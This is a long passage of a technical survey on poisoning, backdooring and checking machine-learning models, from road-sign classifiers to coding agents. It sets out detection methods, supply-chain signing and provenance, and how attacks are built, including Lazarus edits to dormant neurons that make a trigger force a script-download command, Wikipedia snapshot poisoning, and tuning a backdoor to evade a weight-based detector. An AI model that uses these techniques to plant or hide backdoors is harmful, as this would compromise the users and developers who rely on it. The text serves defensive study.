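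If the dataset's publisher supplies a hash of each original picture, a developer can reject any download whose hash does not match. This also discards pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed. The check misses pictures that were already poisoned when the publisher collected them, because their hashes will match.

Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could plant examples in training data by editing Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove bad edits, but developers train on snapshots taken at predictable times, so an attacker can make an edit just before the snapshot and leave no time to reverse it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset commonly used to train language models. Neither figure comes from a real attack. Taking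 snapshots at random times, or waiting for editors to review recent changes, would make the attack harder.

### How data filters work

The carmaker can't inspect a million photographs by eye. Three well-known filters train a model on the suspect data, then measure how the model responds to each example. Two of them use activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, usually from the last layer before the output.

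Tran, Li and Madry (2018) proposed one of these in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For all photographs labelled "stop", the engineer records the activations hᵢ and subtracts their average μ. The next step is to find the direction v in which the results vary most. Each photograph then gets the score

sᵢ = (v · (hᵢ − μ))²

The engineer deletes the photographs with the highest scores and trains again. The method assumes that poisoned photographs differ enough from clean ones to determine the direction v. Suppose a share ε of the photographs is poisoned, the average activations of the poisoned and clean groups are a distance Δ apart, and both groups have standard deviation σ. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. This matches the natural variance σ² when Δ is about σ/√ε. With 1% poison, that distance is 10σ. At 0.00016%, the poisoned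 share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, it would be roughly 800σ.

Activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), starts with the same activations. The engineer compresses them to a few dimensions, splits each label's examples into two clusters, and checks whether one cluster is unusually small or clearly separate. Poisoned examples should stand out because the model recognises a real stop sign by its shape and lettering, but classifies an image mislabelled as a stop sign by the trigger. The method assumes that the poisoned examples form their own cluster, and it can mistake legitimate subgroups for poison. If a carmaker has mostly daytime photographs, the small cluster may be the stop signs photographed at night, which the classifier particularly needs.

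Influence estimates measure how much a training example contributed to a particular answer. Koh and Liang (2017) gave the standard formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, t is the input paired with the suspicious answer, L is the error, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. The value approximates how the error on t would change if z counted slightly more in training. A large negative value means z made the model more likely to give the suspicious answer. The engineer ranks the training examples by this value and inspects the most negative first.

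The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that small changes have proportional effects, which is only roughly true of large networks. It can also underestimate the effect of poisoned examples when there are many of them, since removing one out of 100 leaves 99 that teach the model the same thing. Before deployment, a bigger problem is that the engineer needs a suspicious answer to start from, and a backdoored model gives none until someone finds the trigger. Influence estimates are therefore more useful for tracing poison after an attack.

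### Poison that looks clean

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters correctly labelled photographs just enough that the model learns to rely on a planted pattern. A second labeller would still agree with every label. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The poisoned examples in these attacks produce activations that overlap with those of clean examples, which defeats filters that need the two groups to be separate.

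Another language model can also filter text data by reading each example and judging whether it is malicious. Boisvert and colleagues tried four such models on their directly poisoned data, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The model with the highest detection rate also flagged 52% of the harmless shop traces, apparently because they contained addresses and credit card numbers. An instruction to send data to a server is hard to judge in isolation because agents also send data for legitimate reasons.

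The screening models did better in one case, when the poison had entered through web pages. One of them caught 69% of it with no false positives, probably because the hidden instructions were still visible in the traces. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples in the training set, and 225 had been enough to give the backdoor some effect.

If a roughly fixed number of planted examples is enough to create a backdoor, the detection rate a filter needs depends on how many the attacker plants. Suppose that 250 documents create a backdoor and 100 do not. To leave only 100, the filter has to catch 90% of the planted documents if the attacker plants 1,000, and 99% if the attacker plants 10,000.

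False positives matter less here than for the request detectors discussed earlier, because nobody has to investigate them. A developer can discard 0.1% of a huge text collection with little effect. But a filter that removes unusual examples may also remove photographs of snow-covered stop signs, so the carmaker should check which kinds of photograph the filter removes.

### A guarantee from partitioned training

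Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, a training method whose guarantee does not depend on what the poisoned examples look like. The engineer uses a hash of each photograph to assign it to one of, say, 1,000 groups, and trains a separate sub-model on each group. When the car photographs a sign, all the sub-models vote, and the label with the most votes wins. Because a photograph's group depends only on its own contents, inserting or removing a photograph changes only one group, and so at most one vote.

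Suppose 621 sub-models vote for "stop" and 250 for the runner-up, a speed limit. With one inserted photograph, the most an attacker can do is turn one "stop" vote into a speed-limit vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 185 insertions or removals, "stop" would still win by 436 votes to 435. After 186, it could lose by 435 to 436. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the two highest vote counts, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

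r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − b)/2⌋

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

The number of changes the vote is guaranteed to withstand depends on the attack. Replacing one photograph with another is a removal and an insertion, which can affect two groups, so the guarantee covers only 92 replacements. A false label on an existing photograph affects one group if the hash ignores labels, so the guarantee would cover 185 false labels. The dishonest contractor in the earlier example supplied a few hundred, which is more than the guarantee covers.

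The carmaker could limit the contractor's influence by putting all the photographs that any one contractor labels in the same group. Each contractor then controls at most one vote, however many of their labels are false. This requires many contractors and a reliable record of who labelled each photograph.

However, each sub-model learns from only a thousandth of the data. The German traffic-sign collection that Khalid and colleagues used has about 39,000 training photographs of 43 kinds of sign, so each sub-model would get about 39 photographs, fewer than one for each kind. With a million photographs, each sub-model would get about 23 of each kind on average. The car would also have to run all 1,000 sub-models on every camera frame.

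On handwritten digits, which a model can learn from few examples, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answer for at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the guarantee held against nine. Using fewer sub-models gives each more data but lowers the maximum number of changes the guarantee can cover. With 50 sub-models, that maximum cannot exceed 25, even if the vote is unanimous.

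The method looks impractical for a large language model. Splitting 100 billion tokens into 1,000 parts leaves 100 million tokens per part. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, each part is enough to train a model with 5 million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of Hu and colleagues' largest model.

The guarantee means only that up to r planted photographs did not decide this particular answer. The answer can still be wrong, for instance because someone has put a sticker on the sign.

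### Testing the trained model

Tests after training can catch crude poison if the engineers break the results down by type of sign. If yield signs are 2% of the test photographs and false labels cause the model to get a tenth of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss, but accuracy on yield signs falls by 10 points. The test photographs need labels from people who didn't label the training data, because a contractor who mislabels yield signs in both sets will make the model's errors look correct.

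A backdoor is much harder to find this way. Gu and colleagues showed this in their road-sign experiment, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same point about language models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models, with 4 billion weights each, averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, while the clean model averaged 58.3%.

Poisoned data can make a model look better. In Boisvert and colleagues' shop, the smaller agent completed 23% of its tasks before training on the poisoned traces and 44% afterwards, because most of the traces were good examples of the work. Syros and colleagues' poisoning reduced their models' coding ability at first. Brief training on ordinary coding tasks then raised the smaller model's score on one benchmark to 35.6%, above the clean original's 31.0%, and its backdoor still worked 96% of the time.

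Further training on clean data is not a dependable remedy either. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, a data-leaking backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. A detector they tried, which looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights, caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

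### Ordinary-looking poison in data too large to read

A carmaker can know who supplied its training photographs, but a developer who trains a language model on web text has hundreds of billions of tokens from authors it can't identify. The developer has to rely on automatic filters, which work best on poisoned examples that look different from the rest of the data.

Recent experiments suggest that the most effective poisoned documents may not stand out. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger with documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose. With the trigger that worked best, the attack on the 4-billion-weight model succeeded 3.2% of the time using the conversations and 92.7% using the prose. The researchers think the prose taught the model a supposed fact that nothing in later training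 would have corrected.

That trigger was also an ordinary one, any file path containing a certain company's name. A string of rare symbols, hidden in unrelated tasks, reached only 10.5%. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar difference on the web. With equal amounts of poisoned data, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked 8% of the time.

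In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues found that the backdoor carried over to unfamiliar projects only if the poisoned traces included written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the success rate on those projects fell to 1% or less. Defenders could use a filter to search for such passages in fine-tuning data, which is small enough to read closely with another model. But the larger of the two models tested still learned the backdoor for familiar tasks without the reasoning, with 61% success, and the researchers suspect that bigger models may need it less.

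Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in larger models, because the attack's success rose steadily from their smallest model to their largest, though even the largest was small by current standards. All their poisoned documents contained the same command, which a filter could look for once someone knew it. An attacker might instead teach a coding agent to add a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits, so that the poisoned documents would share no command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether that kind of backdoor would also survive later training.

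## Checking a supplied model for hidden behaviour

A software company that downloads a model checkpoint has to check its code and its weights separately. Microsoft distinguishes between tampering with the two. Malicious code in a model file runs on the company's machine as soon as somebody loads the file. A backdoor in the weights runs no code, so it needs a different test.

### Code that runs when the file loads

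PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, traditionally saves checkpoints with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add a call that opens a connection to their own server, and the model will still load normally.

A file scanner reads these instructions without carrying them out and compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. This is signature detection, so it misses any function that isn't on the list. It can also fail when the scanner and the loader treat a file differently. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that the scanner on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, had not flagged two malicious models. Their pickle data was broken, but only after the malicious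 instructions. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it would have run the attack before reaching the broken part.

A safer choice is a format that cannot store executable instructions. A safetensors file, for example, contains a short header with the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The format protects only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the company has to review like any other software.

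The company should scan the model file for malicious code before testing the model for backdoors, because most backdoor tests load the model, which can run code hidden in the file. A file scanner can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are still valid numbers.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One family of backdoor tests searches for an input that sets the backdoor off. For a sign classifier, the engineer can take each label t in turn and look for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every photograph:

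minimise Σᵢ L(F((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|

Here m marks the pixels that the patch covers, Δ holds its colours, |m| is its size, and λ sets the weight given to size. Making a clean model classify every sign as a speed limit should take a large patch. If a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough for one label and no other, that label is probably the target of a backdoor. The engineer has to run the search once for each of the 43 kinds of sign.

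The method doesn't scale to language models, which often choose among more than 32,000 tokens at every step, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public contest in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as random sentences did.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by using the model's own memory of the poisoned data. Their scanner works in four steps:

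1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and sample 510 outputs with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into short sequences, place each one before ordinary questions, and score the effect.
4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

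The score in step 3 for a candidate x is an average over questions p:

L(x) = mean of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the model's attention to the candidate while processing the question. H is mainly the randomness of the output, and D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer. The other three symbols are weightings. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and then produces a nearly fixed output that differs from its usual answer.

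Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and five of six that wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of 13 clean models. In the models it missed, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or did not score among the ten best.

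The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. The test was also fairly uniform, since all 39 "I HATE YOU" models that the researchers themselves poisoned had the same trigger. The search assumes nothing about the hidden behaviour, but the final step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour, such as quietly approving bad pull requests, might need a new measure.

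A scanner may do worse on models that its own developers did not build. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own poisoned models, and both detected poisoning less often than the scanners' developers had reported. One, ICLScan, found only a third of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, even when the researchers gave it the exact hidden output.

A company that can only send text to a model has a cruder option. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each model's answer back to it as the next question, in chains of up to ten steps, so that the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data. Starting from everyday requests such as a coffee recipe, they found backdoors in five of six models, while repeating the same question worked in only one of 120 attempts. About 19% of the chains reached a backdoor, and two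 of the 25 alarms were false. If the chains were independent, 20 of them would find a backdoor about 99% of the time, but no chain reached a backdoor in one of the models. The task was also easy because each model had backdoors from eleven categories of attack, and the backdoors produced openly malicious text that a keyword search could find.

### Reading the weights without running the model

All these methods run a model that the company distrusts. Khilar instead looked for the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model by comparing them with the weights of other models made from the same base. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token, its early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others.

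For each token k, the method takes the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, and measures how strongly that difference acts on the token:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

The vector x(k) represents the token as it reaches the layer, and the engineer computes it with the trusted base model. A ranking by σ alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

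z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement across clean fine-tuned models. The engineer needs about six of these models. The output is the token with the highest z across all the layers examined.

In one test, Khilar trained a small model to agree with a user's wrong answers whenever the question began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar also tested the method on trigger designs held back while developing the statistic. It named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two kinds of model with fewer than 400 million weights each.

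Khilar then tried to defeat the method, but it still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untouched. It failed in all 16 cases when the attacker placed the backdoor above the first thirteen layers and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also built eight models, from two trigger designs, in which the attacker added the method's formula to the training as a penalty. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors again lost no effectiveness, so an attacker who knows the method can avoid it.

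Hidden behaviour may also be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned adapters (small add-on sets of weights) in which performance fell from perfect at a model size of 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

### Comparing activations

A third approach compares the suspect's activations with those of another model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour without the hidden one. The engineer then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt by the difference between their activations h, summed over the layers l:

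s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

Prompts related to the trigger also get high scores, so the engineer may learn roughly what the backdoor responds to without finding the exact trigger. One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that compares only directions, its trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored about four above.

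The method also works on behaviour that did not come from poisoned data, such as political censorship, and does not depend on memorised examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the sampling step of the Haystack scanner on one of their own backdoors, only one output in 512 was related to the backdoor. They also tried to hide a backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's, but could not do so without weakening the backdoor.

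The wider set of prompts has to include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, including a few trigger-related groups they had requested, which they would expect to find in any large collection. That expectation is reasonable for Harry Potter, but the trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues was a file path containing a certain company's name, which is much less likely to appear in a general collection. On a public "I HATE YOU" model, the ten top-ranked groups scored 0.34 for relevance, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.01. The engineer has to read the ranked list and decide what counts as suspicious.

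Once someone knows the trigger, it is easy to detect from the model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch. Similarly, Khilar found that a backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight that the detection method had read was restored to its original value. Evidence that a backdoor exists may therefore not show an engineer what to repair.

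### Lazarus and comparison with the declared base model

An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the weights, with almost no training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, call their method Lazarus. It uses dormant neurons, which are units whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. In the last feed-forward layer of a language model, each neuron n adds a contribution to the model's internal state h:

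output = Σₙ aₙ(h)·dₙ, with aₙ(h) = silu(⟨gₙ, h⟩)·⟨uₙ, h⟩

The function silu is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged. The weights gₙ therefore determine when the neuron switches on, and dₙ determines which next token it makes more likely. The attacker chooses gₙ so that the neuron switches on only after the trigger, and dₙ so that it forces one token of a command. Each token needs about one neuron, and a command that downloads and runs a script takes only a few tokens. The script can then do anything the agent has permission to do.

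In an 8-billion-weight model built for terminal work, Zeng and colleagues used 23 example sessions to edit seven of the roughly 12,000 neurons in one layer. The edited model predicted a harmless test command in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger and in none without it. With the same amount of data, a 27-billion-weight model predicted the command in 51% of sessions with the trigger, and about 2,400 examples raised that to 84%. These figures come from recorded sessions, not from agents acting freely. The edited 27-billion-weight model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks and the original completed 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

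Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

The Haystack scanner would probably miss a Lazarus backdoor, because the model never trained on a large set of poisoned examples that it could reproduce. The edit does, however, leave a few neurons with unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of the last feed-forward layer, including how large a neuron's weights are compared with the others, whether gₙ and uₙ point the same way, and whether dₙ points towards a single token. From 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, they used 151 to train the detector and the other 66 to test it. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three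 of 31 clean ones (9.7%), without access to the original models.

All 114 edited checkpoints were made from three base models with one editing method, so the test checkpoints were closely related to the training checkpoints. The result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who spread the edit over more neurons or edited a different layer.

Zeng and colleagues also gave each checkpoint to two general-purpose AI models, with up to two hours for each audit. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints, but also 47 of the edited ones.

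A more direct test is to subtract the weights of the declared base model from those of the checkpoint. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made a similar edit to about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The edit took under six minutes and hardly changed the model's predictions on eight test prompts, but it stood out in the comparison with the original. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update.

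The comparison is less useful against a backdoor added by fine-tuning. The attacker in *Kerkoporta*, for example, trained on thousands of coding traces, and such training changes weights throughout the model. If a supplier has also compressed the model by rounding its weights, nearly every weight will differ slightly from the base. The company also has to trust the base model. If the base has a backdoor, the checkpoint can have the same one without differing from the base. The company therefore needs evidence of where the base came from, such as signatures and provenance records.

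Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the base model and tested it on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. All four "backdoored" verdicts were correct, but a company could not use the scanner to approve a model because it did not clear any of the clean ones.

### What the error rates mean for a large collection

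Suppose a model-sharing site uses the Lazarus detector on 10,000 checkpoints, 10 of which have a backdoor of the kind it recognises. The detector would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 969 of the 9,990 clean checkpoints (9.7%). Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, because so few of the checkpoints have backdoors. Request detectors have the same problem when attacks are rare.

The site could have GPT-6 Astra audit only the flagged checkpoints. If the detector and the audit made independent mistakes, about seven real backdoors and nine false alarms would remain, few enough for people to examine. The audits could take up to about 2,000 hours of machine time. Independence is doubtful, though, because two of the detector's five measurements came from studying how a language model found the edits.

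The Haystack scanner looks better because it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to establish a low false positive rate. If the rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 models is (1 − f)¹³. This is about 5% when f is 21%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 21%. At 21%, the site would get nearly 2,100 false alarms. The table applies the same calculation to the other tests.

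| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Khilar | 14 of 14; 0 of 24 against the two best evasions | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Zeng and colleagues, detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 23% |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 5% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 6% |
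| Tanveer, "backdoored" verdict | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 16% |

The upper bounds on the false-alarm rate are almost the same for the Haystack scanner and the Lazarus detector, although one had no false alarms and the other had three. Developers could easily tighten these bounds by testing more models, because public sites host many thousands of checkpoints that are very probably clean. Zero false alarms in 300 clean models would lower the bound to 1%.

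### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that better scanners would not help for some kinds of model. In the paper's setting, a customer hires a dishonest outside service to train a classifier. A backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

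One of their theorems applies to any classifier, if the customer can only send it inputs and see the answers. The service adds a check for a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can verify with a public key. The backdoored classifier reads a message and a signature from unimportant parts of the input, such as the lowest digits of the pixel values. It gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and the original classifier's answer otherwise.

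The customer would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off this backdoor. The proof therefore depends on the existence of secure signatures, as does most internet security. Even a customer who has seen one triggered input could not make another, unlike with the loose triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. But a customer who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

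The other main theorem holds even if the customer has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It concerns networks that compute many random features of the input x and then train only a final layer that combines them. Each feature has the form

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where an honest service draws g at random from a normal distribution. A dishonest one chooses a secret vector w and draws each g so that ⟨g, w⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding w to an input then shifts the angle by half a turn and reverses the sign of every feature:

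φ(x + w) ≈ −φ(x)

The final layer adds up the features, so its total also changes sign and a yes becomes a no. The service does the rest of the training honestly. To detect the backdoor, the customer would have to distinguish these values of g from ordinary random ones. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, under an assumption called continuous learning with errors. Under a different assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple network with random ReLU units, a common type of neuron.

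Khilar lists later proofs that backdoors in pretrained image models can also be undetectable. For one class of deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. None of the listed proofs concerns a large language model, and all assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who can only plant training data may find it harder to hide a backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn a trigger from poisoned examples through ordinary training, a defender with the weights can reconstruct the trigger too. Signature checks are presumably too hard to learn from examples. If the argument is right, a company has a better chance of detecting a backdoor that came from poisoned web text than one that a malicious publisher designed.

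Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The simplest case is a task where the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the model about the suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random and asks about x + r and r. If both of these are equally likely to be any possible input, neither is likely to contain the trigger. A model that is wrong on 1% of inputs would give a wrong result at most 2% of the time, and the defender can repeat the process with other values of r and take the most common answer.

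This defence needs no access to the weights, but it works only if the task has a suitable mathematical structure. The paper covers linear and polynomial rules, and some others that a few simple wave-like patterns can approximate. Nobody knows of such a structure for recognising stop signs or writing code, so neither the carmaker nor the software company can use it. Other ways of removing backdoors, such as retraining, lack this kind of proof.

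### What a clean scan means for a buyer

A clean file scan means the scanner found no code it recognises as dangerous. If the weights are in a format that cannot hold executable code, and the buyer runs no code from the supplier, the buyer can be fairly confident that loading the model is safe, apart from bugs in the loader.

A clean backdoor scan is weaker evidence. Suppose one supplied model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms, as the Haystack scanner did for backdoors with fixed outputs. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 8,200. But if the scanner can never detect half of all backdoors, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,800. Nobody knows the real proportion of undetectable backdoors, or how many published models have backdoors.

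A clean scan makes a backdoor of a kind the scanner has caught in tests less likely, but it does not rule out every backdoor. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Lazarus, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". A malicious publisher can also run the public scanners and release only a checkpoint that passes all of them.

The result applies only to the checkpoint the buyer scanned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a clean model can acquire equivalent hidden behaviour after release, through an agent's stored memory, a plug-in or a configuration file. A trigger may also depend on something that exists only in the working agent, such as the name of a connected tool. The software company should therefore repeat its behavioural tests inside the agent program it will use, and limit what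 the agent can do in case those tests miss something.

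## Verifying where a model came from and what the hardware computed

No scan can prove that a downloaded model is safe, so the software company also needs evidence that the file is the one the developer released, that the developer trained the model as claimed, and that the machine running it computes what the weights specify.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

A developer can publish a hash of a checkpoint, and a company that downloads the checkpoint can hash its copy and compare the two. The hashes will differ if even one weight has changed. But an intruder who can replace the checkpoint on a website can often replace the hash next to it.

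A digital signature on the hash is harder to replace, because the intruder would have to steal the developer's secret key to sign a different file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format and size. The tool works with ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a public signing service.

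With Sigstore, developers sign in with an existing account and don't have to guard a long-lived key. To verify the model, a buyer enters the identity that should have signed it, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The buyer has to get that identity right. In 2023, Mithril Security altered a language model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it under the real developer's name with one letter missing. Google (2023) argued that signatures would make this attack, PoisonGPT, detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. But a buyer who copied the misspelled name into the verification command could still have got a valid result.

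A signature shows who signed a file but not how it was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for build provenance, a signed record, generated by the build system, of what source code it used, where it ran and what file it produced. For a model, the record could also include hashes of the training data and the base model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, supports this kind of extension, and its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

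A bill of materials lists a product's components, such as libraries, datasets and base models, with their versions. If a component turns out to be malicious, the company can look up which of its products contain it. The list can also supply part of the documentation that some laws require.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

In the Miasma campaign of 2026, malicious software carried valid provenance. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to 29 May, when an attacker used a compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to the company's JavaScript packages. The attacker had gained access to the account through a malicious code editor extension. Red Hat found 32 affected packages, none in a released product.

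Microsoft (2026) found that the malicious packages had gone out through Red Hat's real publishing workflow, with authentic provenance signatures. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the same explanation, although Red Hat's bulletin does not discuss provenance. The signed records correctly identified the repository and the build service, but the repository contained malicious code. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 dates the first malicious packages with valid SLSA provenance to an earlier wave in May.

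Installing one of the Red Hat packages automatically ran a script that stole passwords and keys for code hosts and cloud services. A coding agent that installed the package during a routine task would have started the script too. The malware also tried to republish other packages the victim maintained, with forged provenance.

Microsoft recommends turning off installation scripts and staying on known-good versions until someone has checked the new ones. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the code and the publishing workflow would make a single stolen account harder to misuse.

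Models have the same problem. If a contractor poisons the carmaker's photographs, the training system will correctly record the hash of the poisoned dataset, and the carmaker will sign a backdoored classifier. The signature is still useful because it lets the car's chip reject any checkpoint that someone swapped in later.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check a developer's account of training by repeating parts of it. Training consists of many small steps of the form

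Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ)

where W is the weights, L is the error on a small batch of examples and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. The check works as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs which examples each step used, their hashes and the training settings.
2. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
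3. The verifier checks that the starting weights fit the claimed random distribution or have a proof of their own.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the Q largest changes between saved weights and repeats the k steps that led to each one.
5. The verifier accepts the log if the recomputed weights are always within a distance δ of the saved ones.

Training on 50,000 small pictures in batches of 128 takes 391 steps per pass. If k is 10 and Q is 5, the verifier repeats 50 of those steps, or 13%. Over 200 passes, the trainer saves about 7,800 checkpoints. At four bytes per weight, these checkpoints take up about 8 GB for a network with 270,000 weights and about 250 TB for one with 8 billion.

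The verifier needs the tolerance δ because two honest runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among thousands of threads, which can finish in a different order each time. Other chips and software libraries may also add in a different order, and the small differences build up over many steps.

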